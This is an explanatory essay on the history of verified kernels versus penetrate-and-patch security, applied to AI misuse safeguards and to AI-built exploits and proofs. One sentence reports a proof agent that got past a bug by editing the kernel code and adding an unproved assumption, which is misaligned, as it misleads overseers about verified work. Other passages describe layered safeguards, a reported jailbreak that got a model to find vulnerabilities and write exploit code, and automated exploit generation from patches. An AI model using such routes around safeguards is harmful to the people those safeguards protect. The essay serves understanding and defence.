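# How mainstream computer security improved without verified kernels, and what that implies for AI

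## Security kernels, patching and AI misuse safeguards: the basic ideas

Since the early 1970s, two approaches to protecting computers and the information they hold from misuse have competed. One is to build a small core of software, prove that it enforces the rules, and rely on it for the security of the whole machine. The other, called penetrate and patch, is to attack a system, repair the weaknesses found, and attack it again. Anderson (1972) argued for the proven core in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, on behalf of a panel advising the US Air Force, and gave penetrate and patch little credit. Commercial computing adopted penetrate and patch anyway and added further protections around it. Developers of large AI models now defend them against misuse in a similar way, by attacking their own safeguards, fixing what fails, and using several safeguards in series, and this has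 revived the dispute between the two approaches.

### The kernel and what depends on it

An operating system, such as Windows or Linux, is the software that shares a computer's resources among the other programs running on it. Its innermost part, the kernel, allocates memory, handles the disk and the network, and keeps each program away from the others' data. The kernel needs privileges that ordinary programs lack, so processors have at least two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the hardware confines each one to its own memory, while the kernel runs in supervisor mode, without that restriction.

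A flaw in the kernel puts everything on the machine at risk, because the kernel protects every other program, whereas a flaw in a photo viewer endangers only what the viewer can reach. Whoever controls the kernel can read any file, change any program and remove the evidence. *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979) describes an example. Schell, an Air Force officer, was part of a "tiger team", a group with official permission to break into military computers. The team broke into Multics, the best-designed system it had met, and planted a hidden entrance of fewer than 10 instructions among the 100,000 in the manufacturer's master copy. The manufacturer then shipped it to every Multics installation, and could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked. The team also edited the protected log that Multics kept of unauthorized access.

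The trusted computing base of a system consists of every part whose failure can break the system's security. In 1972 that usually meant the entire operating system. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) attributes this to hardware that granted either full privilege or none. Even a simple service routine ran with full privilege just because it had to read from a user's memory. More than 100,000 instructions ran this way, too many for anyone to check.

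### One bug, from flaw to patch

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for incoming data. A buffer overflow happens when the program writes more data to the buffer than it can hold. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a name and copies in whatever arrives without checking the length. If someone sends 200 bytes, the first 64 fill the buffer and the other 136 overwrite the memory next to it. That memory often includes the return address, which is where the processor will continue once the current routine has finished. An attacker who works out which of the extra bytes land on the return address can replace it and make the processor continue somewhere else, for instance at instructions included in the same 200 bytes.

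The missing length check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to break the system's security. The 200 bytes and any script that delivers them are an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. A patch is the software maker's correction, here perhaps one line that rejects any name longer than 64 bytes. It protects only the machines that install it, and the time between its release and its installation on a given machine is the patch latency. Time to exploit is the time from the patch's release to the first observed attack, and it is negative when the attack comes first. A vulnerability that attackers use before the maker has released a patch is a zero-day.

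Programmers have had decades to learn about this kind of bug. Anderson describes a close relative in an operating system of the time. A routine for moving data between user and system memory did not properly check the addresses it received, so a user could overwrite part of the operating system and take control of the machine. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) cites that passage to date the discovery to no later than 1972. The bug was also avoidable. Karger and Schell, in *Thirty Years Later*, found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics. They give part of the credit to its programming language, PL/I, in which every string has a maximum length and the compiled code cuts off any excess. In C, the language of most later operating systems, a string ends at the next zero byte, wherever that is.

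### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer. Lipner, who sat on Anderson's panel, gives the example of the Military Airlift Command in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. The command did mostly unclassified work but occasionally flew a classified mission, and it still wanted users without clearance on the machine. The panel therefore worried most about someone with a legitimate account who writes hostile programs.

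Anderson's report proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a table of permissions. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access, and each cell shows whether reading, writing or executing is allowed. Anderson set three requirements for the monitor.

1. Nobody can tamper with the mechanism. Otherwise an attacker would simply change it.
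2. It runs on every access. If some programs bypass it, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standards.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Failing that, nobody knows whether it works in all cases.

Anderson then compared a commercial system, Honeywell's GCOS III, with the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the checking stopped whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so some accesses went unchecked. Counting GCOS itself as the monitor would make the monitor 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to analyze. GCOS was not tamperproof either, since a number of test attacks on it had already succeeded.

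A security kernel is the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor. Schell pictures ten to twenty small routines that every other program must call to get information. A verified kernel is one with a mathematical proof that its design or code meets a stated specification. Its main appeal is that the proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of. The kernel protects secrets even if the rest of the software is full of bugs or an enemy wrote some of it. But the proof covers only what the specification states, and only if its assumptions hold. Anderson assumed that the system had identified its users correctly, that locks and guards protected the equipment, and that the hardware worked.

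### The case against penetrate and patch

Tiger teams were the existing way to judge a system, and Anderson thought they could not do the job. A team that gets in has shown that there is a hole. A team that fails has shown only that these people, in the time they had, did not find one, and the security of the system remains unknown. The outcome also depends heavily on who is on the team. (In 1972 the difficulty was still somewhat theoretical, since no tiger team known to the panel had ever failed.)

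Seven years later, Schell gave the fullest version of the argument. Testing every possible program would take longer than the sun will last, so the designer has to find all the holes by ingenuity, while the enemy needs only one. New attackers tend to find new holes even after earlier teams have found all they could. They can also practice on a similar computer of their own and arrive with a finished exploit. Repairs can contain mistakes too. Honeywell corrected every implementation flaw that the tiger team had reported in Multics, but the team broke into the corrected version through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

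There are two claims here, and they need different evidence. The first is that failed attacks do not prove that a system is secure. This is a point of logic that is hard to deny, and nothing in the later history of computing could refute it. The second is a practical claim that finding holes by attacking a system and then patching them adds little security. Whether that is true depends on how many holes there are, how fast new ones appear and how much harder each repair makes the attacker's job. It could easily be true of a mainframe in 1974 and false of a phone today. A system can become much harder to break into without anyone being able to certify that it is secure. Schell was also thinking of the military, which needs prevention "since we cannot sue the KGB", whereas civilians who are wiretapped can turn to the law.

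### The layers around a hosted AI model

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe how developers combine safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Security engineers call this defense in depth. The usual layers are these:

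- Refusal training. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, partly by having people rate its answers and partly by attacking it and training it to resist those attacks.
- Safeguard classifiers. These are separate models, or probes that pick up signals from the main model's internal activity, and they flag or block harmful requests and answers.
- Account monitoring. The developer keeps records of use, looks for suspicious patterns and can suspend an account.
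- Vetted access. The developer reserves the riskiest abilities for people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

Suppose someone asks an AI model for a working exploit against the software that controls a city's water pumps. An input classifier scores the request before the model answers, and the service blocks it if the score is high. Anthropic says that when this happens on its model Claude Fable 5, the request goes to a weaker model instead. If the person disguises the request as a homework exercise, the classifier may let it pass, but the model may still refuse because of its training. If the model starts to comply, an output classifier checks the text and can cut it off. If the answer does get out, the exchange may remain in the logs. A reviewer could then notice that the same account has asked about pump controllers forty times this week and close it, but the person would already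 have the answer.

An engineer at the pump manufacturer might have a good reason to ask the same thing, and vetted access exists for such people. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, that Anthropic offered to vetted security researchers with the guardrails removed.

None of these safeguards amounts to a reference monitor. On a hosted service, a classifier can run on every request, and users cannot get at its code. But it is a neural network, too large for anyone to analyze completely. Its job is also much vaguer than checking a permission table to see whether a user may read a file, because there is no table of all the sentences that would help a poisoner.

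A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should stop. It is roughly equivalent to an exploit in ordinary software. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that security testers particularly care about universal jailbreaks because a harmful project takes many exchanges with the model. The attacker therefore wants a method that keeps working, and a single rude or toxic answer is of little use.

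These safeguards all assume that the developer controls the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The developer's classifiers, account monitoring and vetting don't cover downloaded copies. Refusal training remains in the weights, but whoever downloads them can try to train it away.

### The same argument about AI

Developers test their safeguards by attacking them. Both this practice and its name, red-teaming, came from computer security. Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's existing red teams, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Release decisions can depend on such tests. Anthropic at first considered its Mythos class of models too dangerous to release because of their skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then put Fable 5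 on general sale in June 2026 because it had confidence in new guardrails.

The response was a very pure case of penetrate and patch. According to the Miami Herald (2026), Amazon engineers gave the US Commerce Department a report on June 12 about a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behavior in the report. Anthropic maintained that the technique had enabled only routine defensive work. Whether or not that was right, the fix dealt with the technique that Amazon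 found, and nobody could infer from it how many others remained.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and noticed that recruits from the general public, with limited time, kept returning to topics where the model failed easily, so harder risks might go untested. Anderson made the same complaint about tiger teams: you learn as much about the team as about the system. Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theater, meaning protection for show.

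*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) quantifies this argument by calculating the largest factor by which one test result can shift belief, given a fixed testing budget. In a made-up example, testers send a model 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests, and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the result shifts the odds by a factor of 20 toward a flawless model over one with that failure rate. If the rate were 1 in a million, it would happen 99.7% of the time, so the result barely helps distinguish the model from a flawless one. Anderson's claim was therefore a little too strong, because clean tests are evidence against common failures. They are only very weak evidence against rare ones, which matter because attackers search for requests that work instead of choosing them at random.

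A proof needs a specification, and nobody has written one for harmful help, so it is not obvious what a verified kernel for a language model would be. According to CybersecAsia, the US standards agency NIST recommends continuous red-teaming and repeated updates instead of aiming for perfect prevention. Schell would have recognized this cycle of testing and patching. Commercial computing relied on the same cycle after the Air Force stopped work on its kernel in 1976, and computers still became harder to attack. Vendors patched bugs and added exploit mitigations, which make remaining bugs harder to exploit, and sandboxes, which limit what a compromised program can reach. Some also moved to memory-safe languages, which stop a program from touching memory it isn't entitled to use, and customers bought intrusion-detection tools.

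The critics of 1972 were right that none of this would prove a system secure, but computer security improved anyway. It is less clear whether AI safeguards can improve the same way. One jailbreak may get through several layers of safeguards at once, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Deaths in an epidemic also can't be undone, whereas a company can often restore its files after a break-in.

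## Why verified kernels did not become mainstream

Project Guardian was the Air Force's attempt to build the kernel that Anderson's panel had recommended. Honeywell, MIT and MITRE, a research center that works for the US government, set out to restructure Multics around a security kernel. The Air Force, Honeywell and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the project. Air Force headquarters never fully supported the funding, partly because some senior executives, as Lipner recalls, believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. The funding collapsed in 1976, when the engineers were still early in the design phase.

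ARPA kept paying contractors to build kernels, but by the end of the decade the Pentagon had changed its approach. Steve Walker, who had run ARPA's security research, wanted ordinary computer manufacturers to include secure systems in their normal product lines. The government would publish criteria and grade the systems they submitted. It published the criteria in August 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book.

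### The classes of the Orange Book

The Orange Book distinguishes two kinds of access control. Discretionary control lets the owner of a file decide who may read it. Mandatory control attaches a label such as Secret to every file and a clearance to every user, and the owner cannot override them. The Bell–LaPadula model, the standard mathematical version of mandatory control, has two main rules. Nobody may read a file above their clearance, and a program that can read secrets may not write to a file with a lower label. Without the second rule, a hostile program could copy secrets into a file that anyone can open.

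The classes run from D, the lowest, to A1. The counts below are totals of the yearly figures in Lipner's history and include repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product.

| Class | What a system needed | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing in particular | – |
| C1 | Discretionary control | 1 |
| C2 | Also audit records, and no leftover data from deleted files in new ones | 32 |
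| B1 | Also labels and mandatory control | 28 |
| B2 | Also a documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | Also a convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Also a demonstration, using an approved proof tool, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

An A1 proof covered a system's design but not its code. Early drafts of the criteria had a higher class, A2, for proofs that reached the source code, but the final version moved it to a speculative section. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) suggests why. Judging by one early project, a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

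Verifying only a system's design, and not its code, was controversial. Boyer and Moore, two experts on automated proof, called it a "travesty of mathematical proof", because proving that a design is sound does not show that the running program follows it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought it perfectly sensible. He argued that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone finishes evaluating a system, the vendor is three or four versions further on.

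The government's evaluators expected manufacturers to start at C2, move quickly to B1 (which the staff called "training wheels") and then begin the real work at B2 and above. By 1990 they had completed 12 evaluations at C2, and three products had reached B1. Only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or higher: Multics and SCOMP, a Honeywell minicomputer system that began as part of Project Guardian. By then the evaluators had adopted the slogan "C2 by '92", and a 1987 policy told agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations at C2 then multiplied, but nobody started a new system aimed at B2 or above.

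### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment began work in 1981 on an A1 kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a layer that runs several operating systems on one computer and isolates them from each other. A research prototype was running by 1984, and full testing outside the company began in late 1989. By then the kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements.

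To get the A1 rating, Digital had to write a formal specification of the kernel and use an approved tool to show that the specification was consistent with the security model. The specification would have been more than 12,000 lines long, and the team never finished it. Team members admitted that the formal work and the programming had never fit together as well as they wanted. They were still confident of an A1 rating, and the field test went very well. A proof of the code was not feasible because, at two to six lines a day, 50,000 statements would have taken between 33 and 100 person-years.

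Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990. The manager responsible was Lipner, who 18 years earlier had sat on the panel that asked for such kernels. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote him as saying that cancelling was a better business decision than living with an unprofitable product. The VAX model it ran on was old, and slow for its price. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers, and potential customers complained. Digital was about to offer a time-sharing system to people who were buying workstations. Export controls would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. The company had plans to address these problems but did not believe sales would ever cover the cost.

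Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough buyers, and his account of his own decision deserves some caution, but other companies had much the same experience. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never broke even on it. When it considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5% larger than for a B3 system, so the company gave up further formal work. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, and then gave it away to Walker's consulting firm.

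### Why customers stayed away

Cost and delay made each other worse. Work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, began in 1984, and it received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Products that took this long were expensive, and they were out of date when they reached the market. Government buyers would ask for strong security in their tenders, then waive the requirement and buy something newer and cheaper. Prices stayed high because there were fewer customers to share the development cost. Even for low classes such as C2, evaluators insisted on design documents, and manufacturers hired people to write documents that their own programmers did not use.

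Commercial customers also did not want mandatory controls, and a lower price would not have changed that. A bank has no Secret and Top Secret clearances to enforce, and it worries more about someone altering an account than about someone reading it. The Orange Book tied high assurance to military features, so a simple system without them could not get a high rating, however strong the evidence for its security. European governments saw this as a flaw, and their own criteria rated features and assurance separately.

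The military had trouble with the controls too. Lipner describes an email trial, the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment, in which a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable. Suppose an officer reads a Secret message and then wants to answer an unclassified one. The model bars a mail program that has just read secrets from writing to a file with a lower label, even if the reply contains nothing secret. Designers got around such problems with "trusted processes", programs exempt from the rules, but the exemptions undermined the mathematical case for the model.

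There was also some doubt about what the mathematics had established. In 1985 John McLean, a researcher at the same laboratory, described "System Z", which answers any request by moving every file and user down to the lowest security level. He claimed that one could prove the model's basic security theorem for this plainly insecure system. Whether that refutes the model is disputed, but it illustrates how little a proof is worth when the theorem leaves out something important.

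Finally, when a small industry of vulnerability finders began demonstrating flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, the evaluated products fared no better than the rest, according to Lipner. In 2014 the American evaluation scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not bring enough security to justify their cost. This is strong evidence against the Orange Book's system of evaluation but weak evidence against verified kernels, because 61 of the 76 evaluations in the table were at B1 or below, where a manufacturer needed neither a formal model nor a proof. The products that attackers broke had mostly passed a review of their features and documents.

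### seL4

seL4, the first kernel with a proof of its code, appeared in 2009. It is a microkernel, meaning that it does only the work that requires full hardware privilege, such as controlling access to memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers, the file system and the network software run as separate programs in user mode. The original proof, which Heiser (2026) describes in *seL4*, shows that the kernel's C code implements its specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel has no buffer overflows and cannot crash, and an attacker cannot divert it into running other instructions.

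A kernel can faithfully implement a bad specification, so the researchers later proved that seL4's specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. They also proved that the compiled machine code has the same meaning as the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

The first proof covered 8,500 lines of C. It took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and about 200,000 lines of proof script. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as long would need about 1,100 person-years. Splitting a system into independent modules can save some of that effort, but verifying Windows this way was still impractical.

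The proof has limits, and seL4's developers list them openly:

- It assumes that a small amount of assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct.
- It assumes that the hardware behaves as documented. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses memory so intensively that the contents of neighboring cells change, and the proof offers no protection against that.
- It does not exclude leaks through timing, where one program learns a secret from how long something takes.
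- As of March 2026 it applied only to seL4 running on a single processor core.

seL4 is in real use. It has protected autonomous aircraft for years, and at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021 the US defense research agency invited attendees to steal a drone that ran on it. Nobody managed to. (Anderson's objection to tiger teams applies here as well, of course.) It also runs in national security systems, in an aircraft communication system and in electric cars that the Chinese manufacturer NIO has sold since 2024. These are mostly specialized machines whose makers control all the software. seL4 comes without a file system, network software or drivers, and Heiser, himself one of its developers, calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most successful products came from companies that worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. Ready-made operating systems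 built on seL4 have recently made this easier.

### How many Linux flaws a microkernel would have stopped

In *The Jury Is In* (2018), Biggs, Lee and Heiser tried to measure what ordinary users lose by running a large conventional kernel. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that the public database rated critical as of late 2017 and asked what effect each would have had on a hypothetical operating system built on seL4 with all the functions of Linux. Their test case was a bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the screen. Two of them classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They excluded three flaws that lacked enough information to classify, which left 112.

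| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the danger even without verification | 33 | 29% |
| Removes the danger only if someone has verified the kernel | 12 | 11% |
| Reduces it to loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduces it, but the attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was in a driver for wireless USB devices. Linux loads the driver into the kernel, so an attacker who sent it a malformed network packet could crash the machine and perhaps take it over. On a microkernel, the attacker would control little beyond the driver. One of the 12 was a mistake in handling memory pages on some Nexus devices. A microkernel could contain the same mistake because it also has to manage memory pages, but the proof rules it out for seL4. One of the five was in a touchscreen driver with access to a phone's internal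 wiring. An attacker could use that access to replace the software that starts the phone, which runs before any kernel.

A verified microkernel would have removed 40% of these flaws, and 96% would no longer have been critical. This is the best available estimate of the security lost by not adopting verified kernels, but it is probably too high. It assumes a hypothetical operating system and a hypothetical application that encrypts its files and network traffic because it trusts neither the file service nor the network service. Biggs and colleagues concede that most existing applications are not like that. They also worked at the institution that created seL4 and had to judge each flaw on paper. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points.

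Even so, most of the benefit in the first two rows comes from isolation, which a manufacturer can adopt without proving anything. Moving drivers and services out of the kernel removes 29% of the flaws, and verifying what remains removes another 11 percentage points.

A defender of verification could reasonably reply that the 11 points are flaws in the one component on which all the isolation depends. The complaints about the Orange Book also mostly don't apply to seL4, which imposes no military labels and lets the system's designer choose the policy. Speed is no longer much of an objection either. Slow microkernels caused some famous failures, including a $2 billion one at IBM, but on kernels of seL4's family a message to another program and back takes a fraction of a microsecond. Heiser maintains that seL4's proof took no more effort than conventional engineering of high-assurance software,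 which comes with no guarantee. These are good reasons to use seL4 in a drone or a car. The case is weaker for a laptop, because the file server and the browser on top of the kernel would still have bugs, and such bugs can still expose data, as the fourth row of the table shows.

### Proofs written by AI

By the autumn of 2026, AI had sharply reduced the human labor needed to verify a small kernel. The best evidence is about xv6, a Unix-like operating system used for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used many copies of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to verify all of it in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million. Nobody needed to read most of the proof, because Rocq, a proof checker that does not use AI, accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

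The xv6 proof took two people about seven person-months, assuming they worked on nothing else, against 11 person-years for a kernel of similar size in 2009. That figure leaves out the cost of running the agents. The two proofs also cover different things. The xv6 proof includes several processor cores, the startup code and a file system that survives power failures, but it doesn't establish that one program cannot leak data to another, which was the Air Force's main concern in 1972 and which seL4's confidentiality proof addresses. The work also exposed ten bugs in the xv6 kernel and one in the official processor model it relied on.

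Agents may help with Neumann's old complaint that software changes faster than anyone can verify it. Each time the researchers changed xv6 and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. Maintenance was still a burden in work on other systems. *RAIN (2026)*, an October paper on automating software proofs, says that maintaining verified systems takes considerable expertise, effort and time.

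The researchers still had to do a lot themselves. They designed the main abstractions, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. One agent failed to spot a bug in xv6 and got past it by changing the kernel's code and adding an unproved assumption. More worryingly, the project's theorem about surviving crashes was empty for a time, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. Rocq accepted the proof because it was valid. A long design document recorded the flaw, but the researchers had not read it in full, and they learned of the flaw only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon (2026)*, which is very enthusiastic about machine-checked development, makes the general point that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but has not by itself reduced the work needed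 to trust them.

Results on other software were mixed but improved quickly over the year. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification (2026)* gives an example from March of a theorem about seL4 that language models kept failing to prove, even after several rounds of error messages. In May, *KVerus (2026)* reported a 51% success rate on proofs from whole Rust projects. The tool also verified 23 functions in the memory-management code of a Rust kernel. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation (2026)*, an agent wrote and verified the core of a small processor simulator within 30 minutes.

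Success in proving mathematical theorems is a poor guide to how well AI can verify an operating system. In July 2026, Kan and Kan's *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reported that an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 318 theorems in reglang, a collection where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. But reglang is about the theory of formal languages, and its theorems were already written down. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that strong results in formal mathematics need not carry over to verified code. A mathematician usually knows what a theorem should say before trying to prove it, and the statement then stays the same. For a deployed operating system, someone has to work out what correct behavior is for every driver and system call, and then update that description as the software changes. The amount of code to cover is large,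 since by 2018 Linux was already almost 4,000 times as long as xv6, a small teaching operating system.

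## Patching and the race between fixes and exploits

Nobody could verify Windows or Linux, so their makers fixed flaws one at a time as people found them. Each fix started a race, because attackers could study it to find the original flaw and then attack customers who hadn't yet installed the fix.

### From report to installation

A patch usually begins when someone finds a flaw, sometimes in the hope of a bounty, and reports it privately to the software's maker. Programmers reproduce the problem, trace its cause and write a correction. Testers then check that the correction works and breaks nothing else, which can take longer than writing it because an operating system has to run on a huge variety of hardware. The maker adds a digital signature to the update, and each customer's machine verifies the signature before installing anything, so that a stranger cannot pass off hostile code as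 a patch. Attackers have occasionally broken into the maker's own update channel instead. Finally, a person or a program has to install the update and often restart the machine.

Patch latency covers only the last of these steps, but delays before the release matter too. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so a fix appears in the published source code before users receive it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, looked at 18 Firefox security fixes and found that the median gap was 19 days, which they considered fast by industry standards.

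In January 2002, after several worms had spread through Windows machines, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features. The company then halted work on Windows for about two months while developers took security training and searched old code for flaws. This did not speed up the delivery of patches. In October 2003, Microsoft began releasing most of its patches together on the second Tuesday of each month, so administrators could plan one round of testing and restarts a month. The drawback was that a finished patch might wait weeks for release, although Microsoft still releases the most urgent ones early.

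Browser makers went further and stopped asking the user. Google's Chrome, released in 2008, downloads updates in the background and applies them at the next restart. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, used Google's web server logs to see which browser versions people were running. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the new version, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera, whose users had to reinstall the whole program. Duebendorfer worked at Google, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. Firefox now also updates in the background, and Mozilla recently moved its small releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

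Large organizations kept more control over their updates, and some were harmed because they delayed them. On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry began spreading by itself between Windows machines, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited 59 days earlier. Britain's National Audit Office (2017) reported in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers worldwide. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England, and officials estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health service's IT agency had told trusts in March and April to install the patch. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch was available for them. Hospitals have reasons to delay, since a patch can break the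 software that runs a scanner and a restart takes equipment out of use, but in this case waiting did far more harm.

### How a fix gives away the flaw

An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch, and the differences are often small and lead straight to the flaw. Xiao and colleagues regard publicly known flaws as in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch gives attackers a "roadmap to the bug" that they can use against everyone who has not installed it.

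In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. They observed that programmers often repair a flaw by adding a check that rejects dangerous input, so any input that fails the new check is a good candidate for attacking the old version.

Their example is a program that takes a number from the user, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and requests that many bytes of memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so they can go up to about 4.3 billion before starting again from zero. If a user enters one of the three highest values, the program reserves almost no memory and may then write past the end of it. The patch checks that the sum is larger than the number the user entered. An attacker trying inputs at random would almost never hit one of the three bad values, but one who reads the new check can work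 out exactly what they are.

The researchers' software found the new check, calculated an input that would fail it, and ran the old program on that input to confirm that something unsafe happened. It succeeded on five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the machines using Windows Update to check for a new patch. Someone who received the patch in the first hour could in principle attack most of the other machines, so Brumley and colleagues urged rethinking staggered delivery.

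The Errata Security blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called the paper overstated, and it was partly right. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made the old program behave unsafely as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program. Turning a crash into control of a machine took many more steps, which people still had to do by hand. The method also did not handle patches that add no check, such as one that enlarges a buffer. But hackers were already working backward from patches without such tools, and the question was how long the manual steps would keep slowing them down.

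The remaining steps between a patch and a working exploit slowed attackers for more than a decade. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic cite a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which 16 of 25 known flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. Then AI models learned to do most of those steps. Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages, and 21 for the Windows kernel, without the Windows source code. For 14 of the Firefox patches and 18 of the Windows ones, the model found inputs that crashed the unpatched version through the repaired flaw. It produced eight working exploits for each product.

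The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour and was ready 18 days before the release containing the fix. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which is probably fairly fast, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the machines in a fleet, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

These were not complete attacks. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and the Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Still, writing the exploit, which used to be the step that needed the rarest skills, had become cheap.

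Criminals were soon doing the same. In November 2026 Google described an AI tool named exploit_agent, which its researchers had found on an exposed server (Riley 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The tool used several language models and continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it found a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it with no human involved. The server also held data taken from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Only two months earlier, Google had said that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind against real targets.

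In an August 2026 case, attackers combined two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, another campaign began that hit hundreds of organizations. GreyNoise, the company tracking it, believes those attackers also used language models to write their exploits.

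### How far behind the defenders are

Mandiant's figure for the average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the last figure to mean that attacks now routinely begin before a patch exists.

Patches are still useful despite the negative average. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, and one zero-day that went unnoticed for months can outweigh several flaws that attackers took up after the patch. Other attackers also usually follow the first ones. In 2025 at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day, and three more joined in after patches came out in late July. A customer who patched immediately could still have kept out those three. With a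 negative average, however, installing patches faster can't stop the earliest attacks. Patching also does little about other ways of breaking in, and exploits accounted for only 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025.

Defenders, meanwhile, take months to patch flaws. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the credit-rating agency Moody's in which the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The median for other flaws was 107 days, only 20 days longer. These figures cannot be compared directly with Mandiant's, because they are medians and come from a different set of flaws, but they do suggest that many organizations leave known flaws unpatched for about three months.

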